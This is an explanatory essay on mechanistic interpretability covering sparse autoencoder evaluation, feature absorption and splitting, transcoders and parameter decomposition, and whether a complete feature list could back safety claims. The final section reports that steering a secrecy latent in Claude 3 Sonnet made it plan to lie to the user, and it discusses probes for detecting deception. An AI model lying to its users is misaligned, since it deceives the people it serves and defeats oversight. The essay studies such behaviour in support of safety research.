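Researchers can't run a recovery test on a real language model, but they can test how well a deliberately bad dictionary scores. Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders with 73,728 latents on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, an open language model from Google, and compared them with versions in which part of the dictionary was set to random values. One version froze the decoder directions at their random starting values. A looser version let each direction move but kept its cosine similarity with its starting value at 0.8 or more. A third froze the encoder's patterns.

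The table gives results for BatchTopK with 160 active latents. The probing score measures how well the best single latent predicts a concept, such as a person's profession. The editing score measures whether changing some latents alters one fact, such as the country a city is in, without altering other facts.

| Dictionary | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
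| Directions kept near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions frozen | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder frozen | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The autoencoder whose directions were kept near their random start scored 0.88 on label accuracy, while the fully trained one scored 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that current scores are not enough to establish that an autoencoder has found meaningful features.

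The conclusion is right about the scores, but "random" overstates how little some of these dictionaries learned. The authors calculate that a given feature has a chance of less than one in 10³¹⁵ of lying within the allowed distance of any random starting direction, so the near-random version should not be able to match the model's features. However, it can still lean towards them. Suppose r is a latent's starting direction and v is a feature direction at right angles to it. The latent is allowed to move to

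0.8r + 0.6v

which has length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the feature. For a random direction in 2,304 dimensions, the typical figure is 0.02. A dictionary whose latents all lean this far towards real features has learned a good deal, even though it would fail a test with a threshold of 0.8.

Korznikov and colleagues also tried tighter limits. When each latent had to keep a similarity of at least 0.95 to its starting direction, it could have a similarity of at most about 0.31 to a feature at right angles to that direction. Explained variance fell to 0.69 and the editing score to 0.68, while the probing score fell only to 0.64.

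Dictionaries with completely frozen directions explain much less variance than trained ones. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama-3-8B, the trained dictionaries significantly beat the random ones in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. Each comparison used three training runs, which is too few to conclude that the dictionaries are equally good in the other comparisons.

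The editing score can be uninformative. On Llama, a dictionary with frozen directions explained none of the variance and scored 0.50 on probing, which is chance level. Its editing score was still 0.485, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained version. This score averages one part for changing the intended fact and another for preserving the others, so an edit that does nothing gets about half the maximum score.

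When the decoder is frozen, the encoder can still learn when each latent should fire, and label accuracy tests only that. The version with a frozen encoder is therefore a better control for this score. Only about 30% of its latents had a label accuracy above 0.7, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

TopK did well in the recovery test, but on Gemma its random versions again scored close to the trained one. Korznikov and colleagues infer that its success in the recovery test was an artifact of the artificial data. But they also argue that these scores cannot be used to determine whether an autoencoder has found the model's features. If so, the scores are not evidence that TopK failed to find them in Gemma. They describe their work as a critique of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not a rejection of the method.

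### Supervised dictionaries as a yardstick

Researchers can also choose a narrow task whose relevant features they think they know. Karvonen and co-authors did this with models trained on board games, comparing latents with facts about the board, such as whether a knight is on a particular square. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, object that facts meaningful to people may not be the ones a model computes with. They therefore chose a task whose mechanism others had already studied in GPT-2 Small.

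In this task, the model reads a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" and should continue with "Mary". Makelov and colleagues described each sentence by three attributes: the correct answer, the repeated name and which name comes first. They computed a direction for "the answer is Mary" by averaging the activations over all sentences with that answer and subtracting the average over all sentences. They did the same for every other value of the three attributes. An activation should then be roughly the overall average plus the three directions that match the sentence's attributes.

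This supervised dictionary passed tests that an ordinary one might fail. Replacing the model's activations with the dictionary's reconstructions preserved performance on the task. Replacing the direction for "Mary" with the direction for another name changed the model's answer in much the same way as changing the name in the sentence. The supervised dictionary gives a realistic target for dictionaries fitted without labels for the relevant attributes.

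To compare autoencoders fairly with the supervised dictionary, Makelov and colleagues let each edit remove one latent and add another, without requiring the latents to match the dictionary's directions. They then checked whether the model predicted the same word as it did with the correct activation. Autoencoders with an L1 penalty did much worse than the supervised dictionary, but two newer designs, including TopK, came close. An autoencoder with decoder directions frozen at random values did significantly worse, so this test, unlike some of the scores above, distinguishes learned decoder directions from random ones.

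The successful autoencoders had advantages they would lack in general use. Makelov and colleagues trained them only on sentences from this task and allowed three active latents in the TopK version because the supervised dictionary also uses three. Autoencoders trained on ordinary web text did worse.

Good edits didn't require one latent per attribute. The autoencoders seemed to learn latents for small, overlapping groups of names, so that several latents together specified one name. These latents did not match the supervised directions one-to-one.

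In one part of the model, the autoencoders also missed features that the model used. The activations there contained both the correct answer and the repeated name, and deleting either had a similar effect on the output. In the best runs, the autoencoders had a reasonably accurate latent for most of the answer names, but no run had one for more than 22 of the 216 repeated names, whatever the dictionary size or penalty. The directions for answers were slightly longer than those for repeated names, which Makelov and colleagues suspected was the reason. When they subtracted part of the answer directions from the activations, the number of latents for repeated names rose.

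### When the loss favours the wrong dictionary

Some of these failures might disappear with more data or better training. Others would remain even if training reached the lowest possible loss, because the dictionary with the lowest loss does not always match the model's own features.

#### Absorption

The earlier example of dogs and greyhounds is enough to show this. Let p be the direction for "dog" and g the direction that a greyhound adds, both of length 1 and at right angles. The activation is p for other dogs and p + g for greyhounds. The dictionary has two latents. The first has direction p, and the second has direction g + δp, rescaled to length 1, where δ is between 0 and 1. When δ is 0, these are the model's own directions. For any δ, the dictionary can rebuild a greyhound exactly, because

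p + g = (1 − δ)p + (g + δp)

The second latent's direction has length 1, so its value has to be the length of g + δp, which is √(1 + δ²). The L1 penalty for a greyhound is therefore

λ(1 − δ + √(1 + δ²))

| δ | "Dog" latent | "Greyhound" latent | Penalty ÷ λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.12 | 1.62 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

The slope of the penalty is λ(δ/√(1 + δ²) − 1), which is always negative, so the penalty keeps falling as δ rises to 1. Other dogs still activate only the "dog" latent, with value 1, so their loss does not change. A standard encoder can produce these values by using the pattern p − δg for the first latent and √(1 + δ²)g for the second. The loss is therefore lowest when the "dog" latent does not activate on greyhounds. A limit on the number of active latents also favors this solution, since at δ = 1 a greyhound needs one latent instead of two.

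The specific latent has then absorbed the general one. Bal recounts that Chanin and co-authors had earlier found absorption in real language models. Latents that seemed to represent one concept failed to fire on some inputs where the concept was plainly present, and changing the dictionary's size or sparsity didn't solve the problem.

With absorption, the "dog" latent still has exactly the right direction, so it would count as recovered in a test that compares directions, but anyone using it to detect dogs would miss every greyhound. The "greyhound" latent fires at the right times, but its cosine similarity with g is only 0.71.

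Bal found a related mismatch without any hierarchy. When a toy model stores two features in opposite directions, one latent can seem to match both if the comparison ignores sign. But the latent's value cannot be negative, so it fires for only one. In a well-trained autoencoder, 2 of the 22 latents that matched a feature never fired when that feature was present, compared with 17 of 22 in a poorly trained one.

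#### Merging

A dictionary with too few latents can instead mix two features in one latent. Suppose it has room for only one latent, and half of the dogs in the data are greyhounds. Ignoring the penalty, a latent with direction p reconstructs other dogs perfectly and leaves an error of 1 for each greyhound, for an average of 0.5. The best single direction is about 0.85p + 0.53g, which represents neither feature correctly but reduces the average error to 0.19.

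Researchers call this hedging, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso link it to features that tend to occur together. It is another reason to doubt small dictionaries, which not only leave features out but can also have distorted latent directions because of the missing features. If dictionaries for language models always have fewer latents than the model has features, some merging is likely in all of them.

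#### Splitting

Adding latents can create spurious ones. Makelov and colleagues noticed that their autoencoders split a two-valued attribute, which name comes first, into ten or more latents. Most of these fired on small groups of sentences with no clear meaning in common. Similar latents appeared across random seeds and training sets, so overfitting didn't fully explain them.

Makelov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data that has one obvious description. Each activation has 100 numbers and comes from one of two round clouds of points, centred on μ and −μ, where μ has length 2. The natural dictionary has two latents, one for each cloud. They compared the best dictionary of this kind with one whose 1,000 directions they took from random samples of the same data. The random dictionary had a lower total loss at every penalty strength where the two-latent dictionary was still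 active on more than about 2% of the points. They estimated both losses for unlimited data, so a larger training set would not change the result.

This seems to be because most of the variation is inside the clouds. The average squared length of an activation is 104, and the distance of the centres from zero accounts for only 4 of that. A dictionary that encodes only which cloud a point came from can therefore explain less than 4% of the total. Among 1,000 random directions, some will point roughly towards any given sample, and using them reconstructs a little of the rest. The loss doesn't reward leaving noise unreconstructed, and a real activation may contain much that isn't a feature.

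#### Correct directions with incorrect values

Cui, Zhang and colleagues, in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, study recovery theoretically in a simpler setting, where features occur independently. They derive an exact formula for the best autoencoder. That autoencoder recovers the features if they are extremely sparse, but in general some feature values shrink and others vanish.

Both effects appeared in the earlier example of three directions in a plane. The ReLU readout used the correct directions, but it reduced a value of 1 to 0.8 and missed a second active feature. Cui and colleagues add that shrinking can change which feature appears strongest. That would be worse than uniform shrinking for anyone who labels latents by their strongest activations.

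### Revised objectives

One way to address a loss that favours wrong dictionaries is to change the loss. The best-known attempt is the Matryoshka autoencoder, which orders the latents and trains nested groups of them, such as the first 1,000, the first 4,000 and all of them, to each rebuild the activation without the rest. The total loss is the sum of the group losses. This encourages the early latents to represent general features, which are useful in every group.

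The dog example shows why this discourages absorption. Suppose the "dog" latent also has to reconstruct greyhounds without the "greyhound" latent. Its value for them is 1 − δ, which leaves an error of δp + g, with squared length 1 + δ². Absorption therefore adds δ² to the loss. If the latents' directions keep the form above and λ is small, the total loss is now lowest when δ is about λ, instead of 1.

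However, an early group is a small dictionary, so it is also under pressure to merge features. If the "dog" latent has to reconstruct greyhounds alone, its best direction shifts towards g. Matryoshka training therefore reduces one error and may increase the other. This might help explain why it did well in one study with known features and badly in another, though neither study establishes that.

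Cui and colleagues instead give each number in h a weight in the reconstruction loss. The weight is near 1 if the number seems to reflect a single feature and lower if it seems to mix several, so that interference counts for less. They report improvements on artificial data and on trained language and vision models. But setting the weights requires estimating which numbers are monosemantic, and for this they use proxies such as each number's variance.

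Ordinary methods can also recover features under the right conditions. Bal trained TopK autoencoders on a toy model that represented 22 features in 8 dimensions, with only one or two active at a time on average. The table shows the results as more latents were allowed to be active. A feature counted as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 with it, in either direction.

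| Latents allowed per input | Reconstruction error | Share of features recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0106 | 100% |
| 6 | 0.0017 | 53% |
| 9 | 0.0006 | 23% |
| 13 | 0.0003 | 11% |

The dictionary with the worst reconstruction recovered all 22 directions, while the one with an error about 34 times smaller recovered about two. Extra active latents allow an activation to be reconstructed in many ways, so the correct directions lose their advantage. A researcher who had only the reconstruction error would therefore choose thirteen active latents instead of the four they would choose if they knew the true features.

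## Explaining a network's computation as the standard

Even a dictionary that matched every feature direction would not explain how the network computes one feature from others. Some researchers hold that superposition is solved only when they can explain this computation. That raises the standard from L3 (identified) to L6 (mechanistically faithful) on the scale that Shi and colleagues propose. The 2022 plan was to list the features and then study how they interact, but researchers may have to study the interactions to know which list is right.

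### Features of the activations and features of the model

Chughtai and Bushnaq (2025), in *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, make the best case for this view. They distinguish "features of the activations", which describe the statistical structure of one layer's activations, from "features of the model", which are the variables the model computes with. To define the latter more precisely, they suggest drawing a graph with a node for each feature and an edge wherever one feature helps compute another. The features of the model are the ones that make this graph simplest.

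Explaining a network's activations can differ from explaining its computation because activations contain structure from the data. Suppose a model receives two numbers, x and y, that always fall on a complicated curve in its training data, but the model never uses this fact. Its activations still trace out the curve, so a dictionary will probably describe the curve, piece by piece.

They can also differ because of how networks approximate functions. Chughtai and Bushnaq imagine ten neurons that together compute x², but three are enough to show the problem. Let the neurons be ReLU(x), ReLU(x − 1) and ReLU(x − 2), with output weights 1, 2 and 2:

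| x | Activations | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 1 |
| 2 | (2, 1, 0) | 4 |
| 3 | (3, 2, 1) | 9 |

The next layer depends only on how far the activations extend along (1, 2, 2). But over these four inputs, the activations vary most along roughly (1, 0.74, 0.33), about 36 degrees away. A method that uses only the activations has no basis for picking out (1, 2, 2).

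Here one could just look at the output weights, but that is much harder if the network computes many functions with the same neurons. Chughtai and Bushnaq describe a layer of 40,000 neurons that computes 80,000 functions, using ten neurons for each. Each function occupies a ten-dimensional subspace, the subspaces overlap, and perhaps only one direction in each affects later layers. A dictionary might contain many latents that fire on the inputs to one function and so look meaningful, although none is the variable that the next layer uses.

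I find it easiest to see the force of the argument by comparing two networks.

Suppose two networks are identical up to some layer, but after that layer one reads colour and shape separately while the other reads combinations such as "blue square". Their activations at that layer are the same, so any method that uses only those activations gives both networks the same dictionary, which must be wrong for at least one of them.

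Sparsity doesn't settle the matter either. It favoured the combined list in the earlier examples, but it can favour the separate one. If two properties have nine values each, and three values of each are active at once, the combined list has nine active entries and the separate list has six. Chughtai and Bushnaq point out that the network might still compute with the combinations, because they suit its later layers.

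### Replies to the argument

One of several objections to the post on the forum LessWrong was that researchers can test a candidate feature by changing it and seeing whether the output changes as expected. Chughtai and Bushnaq agree that this gives some evidence. But nobody knows exactly what the output should be after the change, so the test can't easily distinguish the model's own direction from a nearby one.

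Another commenter argued that "red square" and "red circle" are useful even if the model uses "red", because they name the right concepts at a different level of detail. Chughtai and Bushnaq answered that the same defence would work for neurons. They said that neurons represent the activations with no error and that every feature direction is a combination of them, so it is too weak a standard to require only that the right information be present in some form. The commenter replied that people can understand "red square" but not a list of neuron values, which seems right to me as far as it goes.

 

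A third objection is that weights alone don't show what a network's computation means, so an account of them still has to refer to inputs and activations. For example, someone who knows every weight of a classifier that separates A from B can conclude nothing about its safety without also knowing what A and B are.

Chughtai and Bushnaq concede that theirs is "not a knockdown argument". The argument shows that one layer's activations don't determine the model's features. The toy examples can't establish how often dictionaries go wrong for this reason, which is an empirical question.

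### Computing more functions than there are neurons

A layer can compute more functions than it has neurons, which researchers call computation in superposition. This makes the layer's computation harder to explain than if each neuron computed one thing. Computation in superposition differs from storing features in superposition because the layer has to produce new features, not just preserve existing ones.

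Shi and colleagues describe a construction by Hänni and co-authors that computes the AND of every pair of binary inputs when few inputs are 1 at once. Each neuron adds up a random subset of the inputs, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU, so it fires only if at least two of its inputs are 1. One reads off "i AND j" by averaging the outputs of the neurons that receive both i and j.

Suppose there are 1,000 inputs and 10,000 neurons, and each neuron receives each input with probability 0.05. A typical pair of inputs, i and j, shares about 25 neurons. If only i and j are active, all 25 output 1, and if only i is active, they all output 0. If i is active with two unrelated inputs, some of the 25 neurons also receive one of those, and their average output is typically about 0.1. Checking whether the average exceeds one half therefore usually gives the right answer, so the ANDs of all 499,500 pairs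 can be read from 10,000 neurons.

No neuron here has a function of its own, so labelling neurons one by one would miss the ANDs. Hänni and co-authors showed that suitable random layers make all the ANDs readable, which means that finding an AND with a probe doesn't show that the model computes it for a purpose.

#### The limit on outputs

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved a limit on how far this can go. Their argument counts bits. Suppose an architecture must be able to output any chosen list of d′ ANDs in any order, depending on how one sets its weights. There are d′! possible orders, so the weights must hold about d′ log d′ bits to specify one. A network with a fixed number of m × m weight matrices and a fixed number of bits per weight holds on the order of m² bits. Therefore

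d′ log d′ ≤ constant × m²

and d′ can be at most of order m²/log m. For m = 10,000, ignoring constants, that is about 11 million outputs. Adler and Shavit also constructed networks that come close to the limit when at most two inputs are active.

A layer can store far more features than this. *Compressed Computation* (2025) infers from this gap that models probably face strong pressure to use as few neurons as possible for each computation.

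Shi and colleagues stress that the limit applies to an architecture that must be able to compute every member of a family of tasks. It is not a maximum number of features for any given network. One particular function can need much less, and the construction with all pairs of inputs needs fewer neurons because its task is fixed. The limit does suggest that the number of weights is a better guide than the number of neurons to how much a network can compute.

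#### Whether trained networks do this

These constructions use designed weights rather than trained ones. Elhage and colleagues' absolute-value networks, described earlier, shared neurons after ordinary training, but later experiments have produced more complicated results.

Braun and co-authors (2025) trained a network with 50 neurons to compute the ReLU of each of 100 sparse features. Its loss was lower than it would have been if it had computed 50 of them perfectly and ignored the rest, which they took as evidence that it computed more functions than it had neurons. Bhagat and co-authors then showed that the network's design added a linear mixture of the features to its target. When they removed the mixture, the network no longer achieved the lower loss. Shi and colleagues note that these were single training runs and that the full mechanism remains unexplained.

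In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the mixture from the start and varied the loss. With squared error, the network again computed half the functions and dropped the others. With the fourth power of the error, it spread the error evenly over all 100. A small calculation shows why. An error of 1 on half the functions gives an average loss of 0.5 with either power. An error of 0.8 on every function gives 0.64 with squares but 0.41 with fourth powers, so spreading the error lowers the loss only in the second case.

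In the network trained with the fourth-power loss, each feature used 5 to 7 of the 50 neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. In every pair tested, copying one feature's pattern of activity onto another feature's neurons made the second feature's output the largest. This is good evidence that training can produce computation in superposition, but weak evidence about language models, which are trained with neither loss and perform very different tasks.

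### Transcoders and replacement models

One way to explain the computation is to replace parts of the network with more readable ones. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs the activations it receives, whereas a transcoder receives the input to an MLP (a transformer's block of neurons) and predicts the block's output using a large dictionary of sparse latents. If the prediction is good, researchers can study the latents instead of the neurons.

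The advantage is that connections between latents are simple. Let latent s in an earlier layer have value aₛ and write along direction dₛ, and let latent t in a later layer read along eₜ. The direct contribution of s to t's input is then

aₛ(dₛ · eₜ)

if attention does not move the information and one ignores the rescaling between layers. Fixing both at their values for a particular input makes all such effects linear. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that the direct effects are then exact, given the fixed attention patterns and scaling.

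Transcoders make mistakes, so researchers add an error node at each MLP. For a given input, the node contains the difference between the MLP's true output and the transcoder's prediction. The replacement model then reproduces the original's output exactly on that input, but only because the error nodes add back what the latents missed. For a new input, researchers have to run the original model again to find the errors.

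The full graph of latents and connections is too large to read. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) keeps the 4,096 latents with the most influence on the output, then prunes to the smallest graph that retains 80% of node influence and 95% of edge influence. The pruned graph explains one output on one prompt.

#### Features spread across layers

An ordinary transcoder covers one layer, but a feature may be spread over several, which is called cross-layer superposition. This can happen because each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so neurons in neighbouring layers receive similar inputs and can act almost like one wider layer. If one layer writes half of a feature's value and the next layer writes the other half, separate transcoders will show two latents where the model has one feature.

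A cross-layer transcoder allows for this. Each latent reads from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the predicted MLP outputs at that layer and every later one, so a single latent can write both halves. But it can also skip steps in the model's computation. If the model computes B from A in a later layer, a latent might compute B directly from the earlier input and leave out A's role.

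In 2025, Anthropic researchers compared the two designs on two scores. The replacement score is the share of the input words' influence on the output that travels through latents and never through an error node. It was 0.61 for cross-layer transcoders and 0.37 for per-layer ones. The completeness score is the average share of a node's input that comes from something other than an error node, weighted by the node's importance. Here the designs were almost equal, at 0.80 for cross-layer transcoders and 0.78 for per-layer ones.

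A crude model suggests that cross-layer transcoders scored higher mainly because their paths were shorter. If 78% of every node's input is explained and each path has four steps, only 0.78⁴, or 37%, of the influence avoids errors at every step. With two steps and 80% explained at each, the figure is 64%. Shorter paths are good if the model's features really are spread across layers, but bad if the transcoder is skipping steps.

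The researchers said their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The graphs are useful for investigating particular behaviours, but are far from a general account of the model.

#### What a perfect replacement would leave out

The natural target for this approach is a replacement model that needs no error nodes. Even that model would explain only the MLPs. Because the attention patterns are held fixed, the graph shows what information moved between words but not why the model attended to those words.

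A perfect score wouldn't show that the latents are the model's variables, either. A transcoder has far more latents than its MLP has neurons, so it can compute the same outputs in a different way. Chughtai and Bushnaq accept that plain transcoders share many of the problems of sparse autoencoders. In the example of the curve, suppose an MLP rotates x and y. A transcoder could predict the result by dividing the curve into pieces and rotating each one, although the MLP doesn't use the curve in its computation.

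### Interference weights

Another problem would remain even with the correct list of features. To explain the model in general, rather than on one prompt, one would like to read the connections dₛ · eₜ directly. But when features are in superposition, the directions of unrelated features overlap, so the connections between them are nonzero. Olah and co-authors discussed these connections as interference weights in 2025.

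Suppose there are a million earlier features with random directions in 1,000 dimensions. An unrelated feature's connection to a given later feature is typically about 1/√1,000, or 0.03. If the later feature depends on ten of the earlier ones, each with a connection of 0.1, then about 1,600 unrelated features will have connections at least that strong by chance. Someone looking at the weights could not pick out the ten.

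The model can still work. If the ten features are active together with value 1, they contribute 1 in total, while a hundred unrelated active features typically contribute interference of about 0.3, which a threshold can remove. Sparsity limits interference when the model runs, but not in the list of weights, because the list includes connections between features that almost never occur together.

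One remedy is to give such pairs less weight. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) scores a connection by multiplying the overlap of the two directions by a measure of how strongly both sides are active on the same text. This makes the important connections easier to find, but the explanation then depends on the sample of text and leaves out effects that appear only when unusual features coincide. The interference weights behind those effects are part of the model and can change its behavior on some inputs.

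### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition starts from a network's weights instead of its activations. The aim is to write the weights as a sum of simple pieces, only a few of which matter for any input. In recent versions, each piece of a weight matrix has the form uvᵀ, so it multiplies u by the input's dot product with v.

The weights alone don't determine the pieces. With the three directions at 120 degrees from the earlier sections,

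w₁w₁ᵀ + w₂w₂ᵀ + w₃w₃ᵀ = 1.5I

where I is the matrix that leaves every vector unchanged. The same matrix is also the sum of two pieces, one for each neuron. Nothing in the matrix itself favours three pieces over two, so the method needs further criteria. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, use four:

- **Parameter faithfulness.** The pieces add up to the original weights.
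- **Minimality.** As few pieces as possible matter for any one input.
- **Mechanistic faithfulness.** Removing any combination of the pieces that don't matter, wholly or partly, leaves the output unchanged.
- **Simplicity.** Each piece contains as little machinery as possible.

The "any combination" requirement rules out decompositions that are just lookup tables. For every input in the data, one could invent a piece that gives the right output on that input alone, then add one last piece so that the total equals the original weights. This decomposition would be faithful to the parameters and need only one piece per input, but it would fail when some of the other pieces were left on, because they would disturb the output.

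Simplicity needs its own criterion because one piece can contain two mechanisms. If both write along u, then uv₁ᵀ + uv₂ᵀ equals u(v₁ + v₂)ᵀ, which has the same form as a single piece. Suppose each mechanism matters on N words, with no overlap. Then each word needs one piece whether or not the mechanisms are merged, so minimality doesn't distinguish the two cases. Bushnaq and colleagues add a penalty that grows slightly faster than the number of words on which a piece matters. The total penalty is 2N log(1 + N) for two separate pieces and 2N log(1 + 2N) for the merged one, so it is lower when the mechanisms are kept separate.

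#### From toy models to a language model

Braun and co-authors (2025) introduced an attribution-based method in which every piece was a full set of weights for the whole network, so it needed a lot of computing resources. The method decided which pieces to keep using attributions, which estimate each piece's influence on the output. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) used pieces of the form uvᵀ instead. It trained a second network to predict which pieces matter on each input, and tested the predictions by removing random amounts of the pieces predicted not to matter.

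These methods recover known mechanisms in toy models, including ones that use superposition. On the network with 100 features and 50 neurons, parameter decomposition finds 100 pieces in the input weights, one for each feature. However, Bhagat and co-authors called this network's computation into question. The pieces match the features the designers had in mind, which is a weaker result than matching an agreed mechanism.

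In 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues replaced purely random removal with a mixture of random and adversarial removal, which uses an optimiser to search for the most damaging combination. They decomposed all 24 attention and MLP weight matrices of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The decomposition used about 10,000 pieces, with an average of 205 needed for each word.

Many attention heads attend to the preceding word. Bushnaq and colleagues traced much of this behavior to one piece of the query weights and one piece of the key weights, both spread over several heads. Removing the interaction between these two pieces destroyed attention to recent words in all the heads that had attended substantially to them. Someone who studied one head at a time would have found several partial copies of the same mechanism.

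#### How faithful the pieces are

The model's normal loss was 2.71. With only the pieces that supposedly mattered, it rose to between 2.94 and 3.02, about what the original model had achieved after 8–12% of its training computation. The adversarial test found combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces whose removal ruins the output. The KL divergence from the original output (a measure of how far the predictions differ) was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for damaging removals and 40 after 320 steps.

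Bushnaq and colleagues want more robustness but doubt that complete robustness is desirable. In a network with superposition, many unused mechanisms each contribute a little interference, and an adversary can combine these contributions until they matter. They suggest requiring robustness only to removals that a researcher might realistically make. This is sensible for editing a model, but it makes the standard depend on what someone plans to do.

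When parameter decomposition was allowed between half and four times as many pieces as in the main experiment, the number in use stayed at 6,500–7,000. The number of transcoder latents in use grew roughly in line with the size of the dictionary. This is an important advantage over transcoders because it suggests that parameter decomposition might give a definite answer to how many parts a network has.

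The evidence that it finds the same parts each time is weaker, and a stable count doesn't help much with identification if the parts themselves change. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) reports that when full decompositions started from different random seeds, the best-matching parts had average cosine similarities of only 0.48 for the directions they write and 0.51 for those they read.

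#### The largest models so far

Two 2026 methods reach larger models by asking for less.

| Work | Model | What they decomposed | What they gave up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bushnaq and colleagues | 4 layers, 67 million parameters | All attention and MLP weights | Robustness to long adversarial searches |
| Vigouroux and Sharkey | 12 layers, 85 million parameters without embeddings | Weights used on chosen inputs | Any account of mechanisms those inputs don't use |
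| Cao and colleagues | GPT-2 Small | All 72 attention and MLP matrices | Explicit training for pieces that sum to the weights and survive removal in any combination |
| Cao and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B | One matrix in each | The same, and the rest of the model |

Vigouroux and Sharkey put everything that their chosen inputs don't use into one large leftover piece. They tried this on two lines of Python, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which the model completes with "np" and "pd". After finding the pieces specific to each line, they swapped the directions that two pairs of pieces write to. The model then completed numpy with "pd" and pandas with "np", and its predictions on most other text hardly changed. This is one of the better tests of mechanistic faithfulness, because the decomposition wasn't trained to make such swaps work. But the example is a short memorised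 phrase, and they caution that knowledge of the world will probably be harder to edit.

Cao and colleagues reintroduce activations by making each piece of a weight matrix share an on-off switch with a latent in a dictionary of activations. Together, the pieces must reproduce the matrix's output. They then tested whether a language model could pick the odd text out among examples that activated a piece, where guessing gives 0.20. The language model scored 0.62 on Gemma and 0.57 on Qwen, compared with 0.20 and 0.22 for pieces from Bushnaq and colleagues' method. This comparison calls for some caution because a rival group trained the baseline.

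The objection to activation-only methods partly applies here too, because the switches come from a sparse dictionary, which may follow the structure of the data. The pieces do have to reproduce a real step of the computation, but a transcoder has the same advantage, and Cao and colleagues show that a transcoder is a special case of their framework.

#### What a complete set of pieces would leave out

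Full success would be a set of simple pieces that sum to the weights, with a reliable account of which ones matter on any input. This would still not be a list of features, because a network may store information that never affects its output, and a decomposition that keeps only what matters would have no piece for it. Such information is a feature under the 2022 definition, but a standard based on computation gives no reason to count it.

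The pieces also would not fully explain the computation. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that they trace how strongly one piece influences another, but not the function that connects them. Several pieces can act on the same neuron at the nonlinearities between weight matrices, where the effect of one piece depends on the others. The AND construction above computes its ANDs at these nonlinearities.

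Some mechanisms may also be impossible to separate by checking which inputs they matter on. In the discussion of *Linkpost interpreting language model parameters*, one respondent concedes that the method would struggle with many circuits in one layer that are all used on every word. There is no agreed measure of how simple a piece is, either. The form uvᵀ and the penalty on frequent use are proxies, and Bushnaq and colleagues say they have no reason to think these are the best ones.

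## Whether a complete list of features would support safety claims

Suppose that one of these methods produced a complete list of a model's features. Elhage and colleagues hoped that such a list would rule out known dangers such as deception. They also hoped that it would help to catch "unknown unknowns", meaning dangers that nobody has thought to test for, since someone who goes through every feature might come across them.

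In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) explains why ordinary testing can't support a claim such as "this model will never lie." Machine learning researchers normally measure average performance on inputs similar to the training data, but this claim is about the worst case, including inputs unlike any that researchers have tried. If a model lies on one input in a billion, its average honesty is almost perfect, but somebody might find that input and use it repeatedly. There are far too many possible inputs to test them all, but there are far fewer features, so researchers might be able to examine every one in a complete set.

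Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. Any harmful behaviour runs through the model's features.
2. The list contains every feature.
3. Researchers can work out what each listed feature represents and does.
4. What they establish about the listed features also holds on inputs that nobody has tested.

If all four are true, researchers could check the features and the connections between them and conclude that certain circuits don't exist. Elhage and colleagues describe enumeration only as a step towards such claims, and Olah calls the idea vague and highly speculative.

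A list that covered only one kind of input would be much easier to make. In toy models, features that tend to occur together often get directions at right angles, so they don't interfere with one another. Someone who studied only recipes might therefore get a clean account of the features in recipes. Elhage and colleagues judged such "local bases" insufficient because safety claims need to hold for all inputs. The direction for "boiling" might overlap with the direction for "fever", and someone studying only recipes would miss the overlap because fever never comes up in them.

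Olah warns that searching directly for a dangerous feature can mislead, although it would be even easier. An image classifier might have a layer that detects snouts, fur and eyes but not yet dog heads. A linear probe trained to find dog heads would still work well on that layer, because those parts together predict a dog head. Similarly, a probe for deception could detect things that usually accompany deception rather than deception itself.

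### How much the largest dictionaries found

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) tried to find the features of Claude 3 Sonnet, which was then Anthropic's medium-sized model and in public use. They trained three sparse autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through the model, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. Each autoencoder explained at least 65% of the variance, with fewer than 300 latents active on an average token.

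Many latents had a specific meaning, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or errors in code. Some were plainly relevant to safety, such as those for biological weapons and for people biding their time while hiding their strength. Changing a latent could also change what the model did. When the researchers set a latent for secrecy to five times its normal maximum, Claude planned in its written reasoning to lie to the user.

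The list of features was still far from complete. Claude could name every London borough and tens of streets in many of them, but even the largest dictionary had a latent for only about 60% of the boroughs. To find these latents, Templeton and colleagues gave the model each borough's name and took the five latents that responded most strongly. Claude described what each one responded to, and a person judged whether any description was specifically about the borough.

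Whether a concept had a latent depended largely on how often the concept appeared in text. Templeton and colleagues tested chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, and found that a dictionary with N latents in use had about an even chance of including a concept that appeared slightly less than once every N tokens. The largest dictionary had only about 12 million latents in use. The rest were "dead", meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. If this pattern holds, a dictionary would need roughly a billion latents in use to have an even chance of including a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

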